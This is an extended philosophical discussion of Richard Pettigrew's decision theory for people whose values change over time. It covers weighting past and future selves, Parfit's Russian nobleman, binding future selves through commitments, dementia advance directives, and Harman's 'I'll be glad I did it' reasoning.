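He gets part of the way there by letting each self judge the whole life instead of only its own part. This helps Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but will stop caring once it exists. During the years of writing, her selves all value a life that contains the finished book, and their approval now counts in favour of starting. Pettigrew does not object to the Unchanging Utility Solution in this revised form, which he regards as the version of his own proposal that gives every self the same weight.

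### A decision on behalf of many selves

Pettigrew's Aggregate Utility Solution treats a person as a group of her past, present and future selves. The present self makes the group's decisions for now, and the next self will soon take over. Since the present self's decisions affect later selves, Pettigrew thinks she has something like a moral duty to take their values into account, though she may give her own a bit more weight.

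To apply the rule, Aneri would go through four steps:

- She lists the lives that each job might lead to, including how her values would develop in each.
- She judges how likely each life is, using her present beliefs.
- For each life, she takes the utilities that the selves in it assign to that life and works out their weighted average. The weights in each life add up to 1.
- She multiplies each average by the probability of that life, adds up the results for each job, and picks the job with the higher total.

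In symbols, the value of an option *a* is

V(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*, given *a*) × Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(*s*)

Here P is her present confidence that *a* would lead to life *s*, Uₛ,ᵢ(*s*) is how much her self at time *i* in that life values it, and αₛ,ᵢ is the weight given to that self.

She averages utilities but not beliefs because, like Franklin, she can already treat what she expects to believe later as evidence.

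Each self judges only the life it belongs to. As an officer, Aneri would value conservation at only 1, but the calculation excludes that number because she won't become an officer if she takes the conservation job.

Suppose that Aneri ignores her past selves, is certain that each job would turn out as expected, and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self the rest. The two options then score:

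- police work: 3α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 7α
- conservation: 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5

Police work scores higher than conservation if α, the weight on her present self, is below 5/7, or about 71%. If she weights the two selves equally, police work scores 6.5 and she should join the police. If she gives her present self 80% of the weight, it scores 4.4 and she should choose conservation.

A vote among Aneri's selves would ignore how much each one cares. Her present self would vote for conservation and her future self as a police officer would vote for the police, and they would tie even if one of them barely cared. Rankings are also hard to combine when there are more voters and more options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining them can always meet three conditions: the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, no one member always gets her way, and the group's ranking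 of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Pettigrew doubts that the last condition matters here, because where other options fall in a self's ranking gives some clue to how strongly it prefers one option to another. But he sees no reason to rely on such clues if the strength of each preference is available.

Aneri's past selves agree with her present one, but other people's may not. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew thinks a person can owe something to a past self whose sacrifices benefit her. Suppose Blandine, who gave up music for physics, saved for years to start a career in a band and will now use those savings to pay for her degree. She does not have to join a band, but giving her earlier ambition no weight seems a little ungrateful.

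### Why an average

Pettigrew's argument for averaging is that a compromise should not be further from anyone's values than it has to be. He calls this the principle of minimal mutilation, and illustrates it with three friends who are thinking of an evening out:

| | Cinema | Darts |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 3 | 6 |
| Pepijn | 8 | 9 |
| Quentin | 6 | 3 |

A compromise that gave the cinema 6 and darts 1 would be poor because raising the 1 to a 4 would bring it closer to all three friends' utilities. On a graph with the cinema's utility on one axis and darts' on the other, the three friends are the corners of a triangle. The weighted averages of their utilities are the points inside the triangle and on its edges. For every point outside the triangle, some other point is closer to all three corners. Any move from a point inside or on the edges takes the compromise further from at least one corner.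 So only weighted averages satisfy the principle, and the same holds for any number of people and options.

This result depends on measuring distance in a straight line, which means squaring the differences between utilities and adding the squares. Pettigrew defends this choice with five conditions that a measure of disagreement should meet, one of which concerns order. Suppose one person gives two options 10 and 9, and another gives them 2 and 1. If the first person's numbers change to 9 and 10, the two people no longer agree about which option is better, so they should count as further apart. The sum of the differences is 16 both before and after the swap, but the sum of their squares rises from 128 to 130. The condition is plausible, though someone who rejected it could accept some compromises that are not averages.

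The argument does not determine which average to use. An average that gives all the weight to Aneri's present self satisfies the principle as well as any other, since any change from it would be a move away from her present values. The argument also assumes that she should seek a compromise between her selves, which a defender of the present self would deny.

### Putting two selves on one scale

Halving all the officer's utilities would leave her preferences unchanged. But she would then value police work at 5 instead of 10, and it could not beat conservation however much weight her utilities received. The calculation makes sense only if both selves' utilities are on the same scale. Economists have long faced this problem when comparing different people's utilities, and R. A. Briggs pointed out in 2015 that it also arises between the selves of one person.

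Measuring the utilities of a single self is easier. Suppose Aneri sets her worst outcome at 0 and her best at 10. If she is indifferent between conservation work for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of the worst, she values conservation at 5. But she chose the 0 and the 10 herself, and they may not represent the same strength of desire when the officer uses them.

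One proposal is to stipulate that every self's best outcome counts as equally good and every self's worst as equally bad. Pettigrew objects that people could then change how much they value something just by using their imaginations. In his example, Michael keeps imagining more horrible ways for a life to go. Each new horror becomes his worst outcome and gets utility 0, which raises his utility for everything above it, including a lemon ice cream.

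The economist John Harsanyi suggested that people can compare utilities by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's preferences, and asking which position they would rather be in. This might work for Aneri, but she would have to accurately imagine being the officer, and Paul denies that people can do this before a transformative experience.

Another approach, which Pettigrew adapts from Jacob Ross's work on comparing moral theories, is to look for things that both selves value equally. Aneri's liking for chocolate and vanilla ice cream presumably won't change when she joins the police. Utilities are assigned to whole outcomes, and the officer values a life of police work and chocolate ice cream more than Aneri does now, but the difference that having chocolate instead of vanilla makes to a life's utility stays the same. Knowing this fixes the size of the units on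 the officer's scale, but not its zero.

The choice of zero matters in Aneri's case because the officer exists in only one of the two lives. With a fixed group of people, moving the zero would add the same amount to every option and make no difference. Subtracting 6 from all the officer's utilities would lower her score for police work from 10 to 4 and leave conservation's score at 5, so her utilities could no longer decide the choice in favor of police work.

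Pettigrew's own answer, the matching intervals solution, compares a change in how much a person values something with the gap between the values they now give two outcomes. Suppose Aneri currently values running her own nature reserve at 10 and police work at 3. If she judges that the value she gives police work will rise by as much as that gap, she can conclude that as an officer she will value it at 3 + 7 = 10. A second comparison, perhaps of how far the value she gives conservation will fall, lets her fix both the zero and the units of her future scale without having to sense the absolute strength of any desire.

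Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons. They often say things like "I care about this far more than I used to", and they seem to mean something by it. But to judge that the rise equals the gap, Aneri must be able to compare the strength of her desires at two times, so anyone who doubts that such comparisons make sense will doubt this one too. Even if they do make sense, Aneri has to make hers before she has been an officer.

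### How finely to describe the outcomes

The rule can also give different advice depending on how much detail Aneri includes. Matthias Hild found this problem in methods that average people's beliefs and utilities separately. In Pettigrew's illustration, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to stay at home, which they both value at 0, or see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would value the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75% confident that it is the biography. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75% confident that it is the drama. Each expects a utility of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 from going, so they should go. But if they first average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds average −1, so they should stay at home.

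Something similar could happen to Aneri. Suppose that as an officer she would care a great deal whether the police in her town were reducing crime, and would value the job at 11 if they were and 1 if they were not. At present she values it at 3 either way. She currently thinks it 50% likely that they reduce crime, but expects that a few years of loyalty to her colleagues would make her 90% confident. As an officer, she would therefore value police work overall at 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10, as before. If her present and future selves are given equal weight, police work scores 6.5, which is higher than conservation.

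If Aneri treats the two possibilities as separate outcomes, police work scores (3 + 11)/2 = 7 if it reduces crime and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 if it doesn't. She is currently 50% confident that it does, so its average score is 4.5, which is lower than conservation's.

Pettigrew's remedy is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of Aneri's selves would care about. This means using the second calculation, which seems right because it takes account of the officer's values without adopting the officer's overconfidence. If Aneri instead expected the evidence to leave her either 90% or 10% confident, with an equal chance of each, both calculations would give 4.5. The problem may therefore be less common than Pettigrew suggests, at least for people who expect their later beliefs to follow the evidence. But following his remedy exactly would require Aneri to foresee everything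 she might come to care about.

### Equal weights and adapting to oppression

Pettigrew denies that people must give every self the same weight, although doing so would be impartial. One of his reasons is that such a requirement would alienate people from their own decisions. Aneri might have little in common with her self of fifty years from now, and if that self's wishes counted as much as her present ones, she could feel she was serving a stranger.

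His more serious objection concerns people who can change either the world or themselves. Suppose a woman lives in an oppressive society. She can campaign to make it somewhat less oppressive, or she can leave it as it is and gradually come to approve of it. The numbers can be the same as Aneri's, with one past self, one present self and one future self:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average with equal weights |
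|---|---|---|---|---|
| She adapts to the oppression | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5.33 |
| She campaigns against it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If all her selves get equal weight, she should adapt. The case for adapting is even stronger if most of her life is still ahead of her, because she then has many more future selves than past ones. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection, after the idea that people who cannot make the world fit their desires should make their desires fit the world. But this woman *can* improve the world, and he finds it intolerable that the rule still requires her to adapt instead.

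She could perhaps refuse to give any weight to a self who approves of oppression. But that would not help in milder cases, where the later values seem to betray the earlier ones without being wicked. People say that someone has "sold out" when he gives up an ideal for a life that is easier to be satisfied with, even if nothing is wrong with that life.

Pettigrew therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values. He takes the idea from Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters between selves is how closely they are connected by memories, beliefs and values. Parfit used the example of a young Russian nobleman who expects to lose his ideals to argue that a change of values can weaken this connection. Only values that bear on the decision count towards the distance. The distance would not increase if the woman's future self disagreed with her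 about something that could not happen whatever she did.

If the adapted self receives a weight of 20%, adapting scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, and the woman should campaign. Pettigrew adds that a future self cannot determine the choice just by having extreme desires, because more extreme desires lie further from her present values and so receive less weight. But this depends on how quickly the weight falls. When the adapted self values the oppressive society at 10, campaigning wins as long as that self's weight is below 2/7, or about 29%. If it valued that society at 100, its weight would have to be below 2/97, or about 2%. If the weight fell more slowly than this, a future self with extreme desires could still determine the choice.

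The remedy protects bad values as well as good ones. Imagine a man who approves of the oppression and could move to a country where he would learn to hate it. His later values would be far from his present ones, so under the remedy he should give them little weight, and he may well decide to stay. Fernanda's choice between portraits and charity is a less dramatic version of the same problem. *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, in which Burri introduces her, points out that Pettigrew could add that morally better values deserve more weight. This would give the right answers about the man and the woman, but those answers would depend on which of their selves has better values and little on the distance between those selves.

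### Where the weights come from

Burri also objects that the theory is less useful in practice than Pettigrew hopes. As a theory of rationality, it requires only that a person's weights add up to 1, so it doesn't determine whether Aneri should give her present self 65% or 75%, and her choice of job depends on the answer. Burri thinks it is mainly useful for checking decisions that people have reached in some other way. Pettigrew accepts that rationality leaves the weights largely open. In the second half of his book, he offers considerations for people to reflect on, such as gratitude to past selves and closeness to future ones.

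The objection is fair, but it matters less in some cases than in others. If the officer valued police work at 5.5 instead of 10, Aneri should join the police only if she gave her present self less than 20% of the weight. Few people would care so little about their present values, so she could choose conservation without settling the exact figure. This may be closer to Pettigrew's original description of the case, in which police work would suit the officer only very slightly better than conservation suits Aneri now. Aneri can at least use the calculation to see how much her decision depends on the weights.

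A more basic worry is that Pettigrew treats future selves as third parties. Anyone who shares Paul's concern for the chooser's own point of view is likely to feel that Aneri isn't like a politician balancing the interests of several constituents. If she joins the police, she will *be* the officer, and when she thinks about that life, she wants to know what it would be like for her. Pettigrew can reply that he lets her give more weight to selves closely connected to her, as people do with their families. But her concern for the officer would still be a kind of concern for somebody else.

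The comparison with a group is also strained because Aneri's choice determines who belongs to it. If she goes into conservation, there will never be an officer who could complain that Aneri ignored her. Pettigrew's rule therefore counts the officer only in the life where she exists. But then Aneri is comparing two groups with different members, and a duty to be fair to a group's members does not obviously determine which group she should bring about.

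### Weights that shift over time

If Aneri always gives her present self the most weight, her decisions will change as she does, even though she is following the same rule. Two days into her police training, she might prefer a future post with some independence, but some years later, when she values conformity more, she might prefer one without it.

Such changes can cost money. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who would rather see *Hamilton* when asked in the morning, but would rather see *In the Heights* when asked in the afternoon. In the morning, a friend offers her a free ticket to *In the Heights*, and she pays £5 to have *Hamilton* instead. In the afternoon she pays another £5 to switch back, so she has spent £10 on a ticket she could have had for nothing. The philosopher Arif Ahmed and many economists regard preferences that allow this as irrational. Aneri could avoid the problem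 by giving each self a weight that never changed, but Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to do this is to weight them all equally, which would bring back the problem of oppression.

He replies that the possibility of losing money does not show that changing one's preferences is irrational. The theatregoer would have done better here if she had preferred *In the Heights* all day. But if her friend had let her choose only once, in the morning, those steadier preferences would have led her to choose the ticket she actually liked less that morning. No other set of preferences would serve her better in every situation, and there is no neutral standard for saying that one would serve her better on average, since she judges what counts as doing well differently in the morning and in the afternoon.

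This seems right about the change itself, but both selves would rather have the ticket to *In the Heights* for free than for £10. If she can foresee in the morning that she will pay to switch back, she has a good reason not to pay in the first place. Aneri can likewise accept that her preferences will change and try not to waste money on arrangements she expects to undo.

### Bykvist's view of prudence

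Other philosophers have asked what would be good for a person whose values change. Phillip Bricker, in *Prudence* (1980), observed that a person's idea of the good at one time may radically conflict with her idea of it at another, which makes it hard to say what a prudent life would be. Pettigrew took the title of his book partly from Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), and he considers Bykvist's approach the closest to his own. The paper discusses someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries, and being married if she stays single. She can't choose by asking which option she would later approve of, because she wouldn't approve of either.

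Bykvist argues that a person choosing between lives should consider only how she would feel about each life while leading it. Suppose that she would quite enjoy being married, even though she would then think single life better still, and that she would be miserable if she stayed single. On Bykvist's view, she should marry, although she will wish she hadn't. Pettigrew's rule likewise ignores the officer's low opinion of conservation work.

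The two views seem to differ about how much Aneri's present opinion of police work matters. For Pettigrew, it is the judgment of one of the selves in that life, and it can decide the matter if given enough weight. On the plainest reading of Bykvist's principle, it counts for little, because Aneri holds it before she has led the life in question. She would value her work at 10 as an officer but only at 5 in conservation, so on this reading it would be prudent to join the police, and she would not have to decide how much weight to give her present self.

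This makes the choice simpler, but it brings back the worry that values are too easy to abandon. The woman in the oppressive society would also feel better about her life if she adapted. Bykvist can reply that prudence concerns only a person's own good, and that the woman may have moral reasons to campaign even if it makes her life worse. Aneri has no such moral reason, since her wish for some independence at work isn't a moral principle. If she turns down the police job because she doesn't want to become someone who likes taking orders, Bykvist's view implies that she is giving up a life that would have been better for her, though she might accept this and still turn the job down.

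## Binding a future self

Aneri can avoid becoming a police officer by turning down the job. Other people expect their values to change whatever they do, and some try to limit what they can choose later. Derek Parfit described the best-known case in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and returned to it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

### The Russian nobleman

A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist. By middle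 age he has lost them. He asks for her consent to revoke the document, and says that he releases her from her promise.

Normally that would settle the matter, since the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Adding "even if I ask you to" makes no difference. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders them to retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgment. A smoker who has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes can't cancel the promise by begging for one. But the Russian is calm and of sound mind, and he now cares about different things.

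His wife may still feel that he can't release her, and that doing what he asks would betray the young man she married. Parfit thinks she can believe this only if the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to. Her promise would then be like one made to a friend, now dead, to help his children, because nobody is left who could release her from it.

### What connects one self to another

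Parfit accepts that the landowner is the same human being. But he thinks that a person's survival consists only in certain physical and psychological relations, and that the psychological ones hold to different degrees. Someone may remember an earlier experience, carry out an earlier intention, or still have an old character trait. Parfit calls these direct links connectedness, which can be strong or weak. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of links. A woman of seventy may remember nothing about being ten, but her memory is still continuous with the girl's if on every day in between she remembered the day before.

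Parfit compares people with nations. Historians talk about Anglo-Saxon England and medieval England almost as if they were two countries. They know how the people and the political system changed, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it was the same nation. He thinks it can be just as natural to talk about a person's "earlier self" after a marked change in character or conviction.

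Weak connections between earlier and later selves may also affect what people deserve and what they owe. Parfit imagines a worthy winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses at ninety that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. He may no longer deserve to be punished. A promise might likewise become less and less binding on the person who made it as she changes. She can promise to help "you and all your later selves", since people can promise to help third parties, but it is doubtful whether she can commit her own later selves.

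Parfit writes only that the wife "might plausibly" regard herself as not released. Pettigrew, who names the couple Pyotr and Anna, thinks Parfit is inviting readers to agree that she should refuse.

### If the later self is someone else

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that Parfit can't apply this idea selectively. If people can commit only themselves, and the landowner is another self, then the young man was giving away somebody else's inheritance. If twenty years can turn the husband into a different self, they may also have turned his wife into someone whom the promise no longer binds. Beck even suggests that she is now a widow, since marriage vows end at death, and so would have no power to revoke the document as his wife.

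The objection about the inheritance is a good one, but the landowner would have trouble using it. He inherits as his father's son, and he is that son only because he is the same person as the young socialist. It would be odd if his change of ideals freed him from the promise without affecting his claim to the land. Parfit could reply that inheritance depends on being the same person while promises depend on psychological connectedness, but he would need to explain why they differ.

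Beck's most useful point is that the landowner, though he has lost his socialism, still has many of the young man's memories, traits and projects. His wife made her promise to the whole man. If his connectedness to the young man comes in degrees, so should his power to release her from the promise. This puts her in a harder position than someone who made a promise to a friend who later died, because the man she promised is still partly there and is asking her not to keep it.

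The philosopher Rebecca Chan describes such changes differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she thinks that someone can remain the same person while acquiring a new practical identity, which includes their core preferences, life goals and way of navigating the world. She holds that self-interest depends on practical identity, and applies this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. Chan argues that if faith would give an unbeliever a new practical identity, the happiness would not benefit the unbeliever who is deciding. The young Russian could make the same argument to anyone who assured him that he would enjoy being rich.

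This doesn't entitle the young Russian to ignore the landowner's interests. Parfit describes a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that it may cause him great suffering in fifty years. If the boy thinks of the older man as someone else, Parfit argues, he should conclude that smoking is morally wrong, because it would be wrong to impose that risk on anyone else. A person who disowns a later self has less reason to be prudent on that self's behalf, but still owes him at least what he would owe a stranger. The Russian therefore probably doesn't owe the landowner an estate, but he shouldn't leave him destitute.

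### Fernando's pension

Pettigrew has a similar case without a wife or a promise. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision if he accepts. He would like to accept, but he expects that when he retires he will want to keep the money for his children. His values will change in this way whichever option he takes. Suppose that he values the options like this:

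| | Fernando now | Fernando at retirement |
|---|---|---|
| He opts in | 8 | 2 |
| He opts out | 4 | 6 |

If he averages his selves as Pettigrew proposes, giving his retired self a weight of *w* and his present self the rest, the options score:

- opting in: 8(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 8 − 6*w*
- opting out: 4(1 − *w*) + 6*w* = 4 + 2*w*

Opting in wins if *w* is below one half. With a weight of 30%, for example, it scores 6.2 and opting out scores 4.6.

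Pettigrew thinks Fernando should opt in, and considers two reasons for giving the retired self less weight. That self is decades away, so he will share few of Fernando's present memories and beliefs, and he will also have different values. Either reason might justify a weight of 30%, but they have different effects if the retired self wants the money more strongly. In the table below, the weight in the third column depends only on the years between the two selves. The weight in the last column also starts at 30%, but halves whenever the straight-line distance between their values, measured as before, doubles.

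| Value of opting out to the retired self | Fernando opts in if that self's weight is below | Weight based on years | Weight based on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 18 | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| 98 | 4% | 30% | 2% |

If the weight is based on years, Fernando opts out once his retired self values opting out at more than about 11. Pettigrew thinks this is wrong, because Fernando shouldn't give up his commitment just because his later self opposes it more strongly. If the weight is based on values, he always opts in, although this again depends on how quickly the weight falls.

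A stronger wish may also have a good cause. Suppose one of Fernando's children becomes seriously ill and needs the money. His present self would presumably want to help a sick child too, so he would have no reason to give his retired self's wishes less weight. But the scheme would still send the money to charity. An irreversible commitment that protects his generosity from a change in his values also prevents him from responding to new circumstances.

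### Abandoned ambitions and deathbed wishes

If Fernando opts out, he will one day be a retired man whose past self cared about charity. It is not obvious that he would then owe that self anything. Parfit writes that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. The philosopher Richard Hare gives the example of a boy who wanted to drive trains and who, as a young classical scholar, is unexpectedly offered a job as an engine driver. Few people would think he should take the old wish into account.

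Parfit stopped wanting to write poetry without deciding that it was any less worthwhile, so he couldn't justify ignoring his old desire by saying it rested on a judgment he now rejected. If rational people must be neutral between different times in their lives, he still had a strong reason to write poems, and he thinks most people would find that hard to believe. But if he can ignore a desire because he no longer has it, he asks, why must he give full weight to desires he doesn't have yet? Anyone who tells Fernando to respect his retired self's wishes, but would let the retired Fernando forget his youthful ones, needs to answer this question.

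According to Viganò's *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (2023), Bykvist holds that a person's past preference counts only if their present preferences support it, which means that past preferences can never override present ones.

Deathbed cases are harder. Pettigrew discusses Bill, who has been an atheist all his adult life and has always valued facing death without religious comfort. Now he is dying and terrified, and he wants a priest. If past values count for nothing, he should call one, and many people are uncomfortable with that. Brandt, who thought that past desires don't matter, suggested that Bill could disregard his new desire because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew replies that Bill would then have to ignore both his old values and his new ones, leaving him nothing to decide by.

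Pettigrew thinks that Bill still has his old values and that fear is tempting him to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who comes to believe in God after spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* at the Vatican. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident and asks for a priest. Her values really have changed, so it seems fine for her to have one. The distinction is sensible, but anyone at Bill's bedside would need to be very sure that his values had not changed before sending the priest away.

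Pettigrew relies instead on gratitude for past sacrifices, and supports this with a case involving two people. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours in manual jobs to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling, and later put her own painting and country walks on hold to teach Roshni. Roshni is now slightly inclined not to go to university, but she knows that her late grandmother wanted her to go. She could reasonably let that decide the matter. Pettigrew proposes that people who have justly benefited from someone's sacrifices must give some weight to that person's wishes, and more weight for greater sacrifices. He applies this to Blandine, whose younger self stayed at home to practise and study while her friends went bowling. Her place to study physics depends partly on that work, so he concludes that she must give at least some weight to her old wish to play in a band.

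However, Pettigrew also says that something counts as a sacrifice only if the person wasn't hoping for a return. He adds this condition to rule out moral blackmail, in which people do favours so that others will owe them something. If young Blandine worked in order to become a musician, she was hoping for a return, so her later self owes her nothing. Pettigrew therefore supposes that she worked to put her later self in a good position to choose. But then Blandine can choose physics and still give her younger self what she wanted.

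### Advance directives in dementia

In an advance directive, a person states which treatments she would refuse if she became unable to decide for herself. Someone who signs one because she dreads dementia may later develop it and seem quite content.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses such a patient in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo had Alzheimer's disease, and a medical student who visited her described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed her peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and painted nearly the same picture repeatedly. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if, while still competent, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

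Dworkin thinks the doctors should follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests in having enjoyable experiences from critical interests in living a life that is good by one's own considered standards. Margo can no longer think about her critical interests, but Dworkin holds that she still has them, since a person's life can go badly in ways they don't notice. When she was able to make such decisions, she decided how her life should end, and nobody with that ability has since changed the decision.

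In her reply, *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives an overall shape, since many take life as it comes. People who sign directives may also know little about what it is like to live with dementia. Someone with another illness can change her mind when she finds out what it is like, but Margo can't reconsider her directive in this way. Dresser thinks the doctors should protect the patient in front of them, who enjoys her life and would lose it if they followed the directive.

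The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if dementia has turned Margo into a different self, holding her to the directive is like holding her to another person's preferences. Parfit's view of promises could explain why Margo can't cancel what her earlier self decided, but it also makes it doubtful that her earlier self had any right to decide for her. Beck's objection about the inheritance applies much more strongly here, because nobody may refuse antibiotics on behalf of a stranger. Dworkin avoids this problem by treating Margo as one person with one life.

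Unlike the Russian landowner, Margo can't consider her old reasons and reject them, so her contentment isn't a change of mind. This supports Dworkin's position. But Margo would lose a life she enjoys, whereas the landowner would lose only an estate. Dresser's position seems better for a patient as happy as Margo. Dworkin's is stronger if the patient is in distress or no longer responds to anything, because following the directive would then deprive her of much less.

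In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows adults to refuse even life-saving treatment in advance, if they do so in writing before a witness. They can withdraw the refusal only while they still have capacity, which favours the earlier self. But the refusal also becomes invalid if the person has done anything else "clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision", a clause that doesn't mention capacity. A lawyer could try to use it on behalf of a patient who has lost capacity but seems content, though enjoying daily life is not obviously inconsistent with refusing treatment.

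### Blocking a change one foresees

Binding a future self is easiest to justify when it guards against a brief temptation. Pettigrew gives the example of wanting to spend five minutes on social media. He knows he will want to stay for half an hour once he logs on, and will afterwards wish he had stayed for only five minutes. He can install an app that logs him off after five minutes. The self who is online will object, but his earlier and later selves will both be glad of it.

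The Russian can't expect that kind of agreement, because his new values will last. Pettigrew notes that, on many theories, taking away options that a person would have chosen makes him less autonomous. If each self has its own claim to autonomy, the document makes the future landowner less autonomous. If only the whole person has such a claim, binding himself may be a way of running his own life, provided that he largely endorses the result. The social media user does, but the Russian may spend half his life regretting it.

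Parfit discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Parfit thinks it would be irrational for him to give equal weight to values that he now considers worthless. As with Effie, he would have reason to adopt the later values already if he expected to become wiser, but should resist them if he expected to become corrupt. Parfit also takes seriously the sceptical question "Why should I assume that I am more likely to be right now?" He notes that it applies to other people's values as well as those of one's later selves, since other sensible people may be just as likely to be right.

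The young Russian therefore needs a reason besides his own dislike to call the change a corruption, and he may have one. In Pettigrew's version, he has watched other young socialists become bourgeois as they grew older. He also expects to stop believing in giving away land at about the time he comes to own some, so he can reasonably suspect that self-interest will be the cause. If people with no land to lose also changed their minds as they aged, he should take more seriously the possibility that they had learned something. Fernando has a weaker case, because wanting to provide for one's children is hardly a corruption.

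Saying "that won't be me" adds little to the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Molouki, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2020) found that people consider changes in morality and personality especially drastic, and consider any change more drastic if it is negative or unwanted. Someone who expects to dislike his later self will therefore find it easy to think of that self as another person. The Russian might not have done so if he had expected to become a more committed socialist, even if he had changed just as much.

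In a reversed version of Parfit's story, a young nobleman despises the peasants and fears he will become a socialist. He signs a document that prevents him from ever giving them land, and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. In middle age he does become a socialist, and he asks her to release him. The connections between his two selves are as weak as in the original story, and his wife has just as much reason to be loyal to the young man she married. Yet most people would probably hope that she lets him revoke the document. If so, the original wife's refusal is attractive at least partly because it helps the peasants get the land.

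Viganò proposes a limit on binding that applies whichever self has the better values. She points out that a present self has power over a future one only because it comes first, and she gives the future self a "right to an open present". She adapts this right from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that parents must not close off a child's important options before the child grows up. A person may pursue her own plans, but she must not destroy the things, such as health, education and an income, that any later self would need to pursue different ones. A young athlete can train for a professional career, for example, but should also get an education. Feinberg himself didn't extend the right to adults, because he thought an adult's present autonomy takes precedence over his probable future good.

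Fernando would respect Viganò's limit, since he keeps nine tenths of his pension, and so would the young socialist if he kept enough to live on. But the nobleman who despises the peasants could respect it too. He could make sure the peasants never get the land and still leave his later self healthy, educated and comfortably off. The best objection to his plan is that his contempt for the peasants is wrong, and he can't see that yet.

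## Being glad afterwards

The nobleman who despises the peasants tries to overrule his later self. People often defer to a later self instead, telling themselves they'll be glad they did it. Pettigrew describes a woman, Deborah, who could go badly wrong by reasoning this way. She wants a baby and can try to conceive either now or in three months. She has a virus, and a child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, the virus will be gone and her child won't face that risk.

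Deborah would now much rather have the healthy child, but she will love whichever child she has. A child conceived now and a child conceived later would be different children, because they would come from different eggs and sperm. Sebo and Paul (2021) observe in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that parents come to prefer having had the very child they have. So if Deborah conceives now, she will be glad she did, but that seems a terrible reason not to wait.

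### Love that comes after the choice

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with a case where the same reasoning seems excellent. She was deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realised that the next day she would be glad to have worked, and concluded that she should. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which is different from being happy. She compares this with a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a child. The girl can predict that she would love the child and wouldn't wish she had waited, but she should still wait.

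Later approval is sometimes easy to dismiss. A drug might make people ruin their lives and feel pleased about it, or an explorer might come home convinced by misleading evidence that an expensive trip was worthwhile. Harman thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the young mother's approval as the result of love clouding her judgment. The mother may see that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still prefer the world that has her child in it. That preference becomes reasonable only once she has a child to love.

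Harman therefore rejects a version of the Reflection Principle for desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she expects that she will later reasonably prefer it and be no worse placed to judge. The principle is more plausible for beliefs, because they always aim at the truth, which stays the same on a given matter. What it is reasonable for a person to prefer changes over time, partly because she comes to love different people.

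People can be glad afterwards for reasons other than love. In an example of Parfit's, a patient may have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday he would prefer the Sunday operation. If he wakes on Sunday unable to remember whether he had the operation the day before, he will hope that he did, because then the pain would be over. Harman thinks that both preferences can be reasonable. The patient could have predicted on Thursday what he would hope on Sunday, but that would still have given him no reason to choose the more painful operation.

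Harman thinks that being glad later is usually good evidence that a choice is right. Working on the paper really is the better option, which is why she should do it and why she would be glad she did. But later gladness is worthless as evidence if a person knows it will come from something else, such as love for a particular person or being unable to identify with whoever she would otherwise have become. Harman applies this to someone who enjoys challenging authority and doesn't mind being a bit lazy, but who knows that the Army Reserves would teach him to value toughness and obedience. He will be glad if he joins, but that doesn't show that he should. The reluctant father's later contentment is weak evidence for the same reason.

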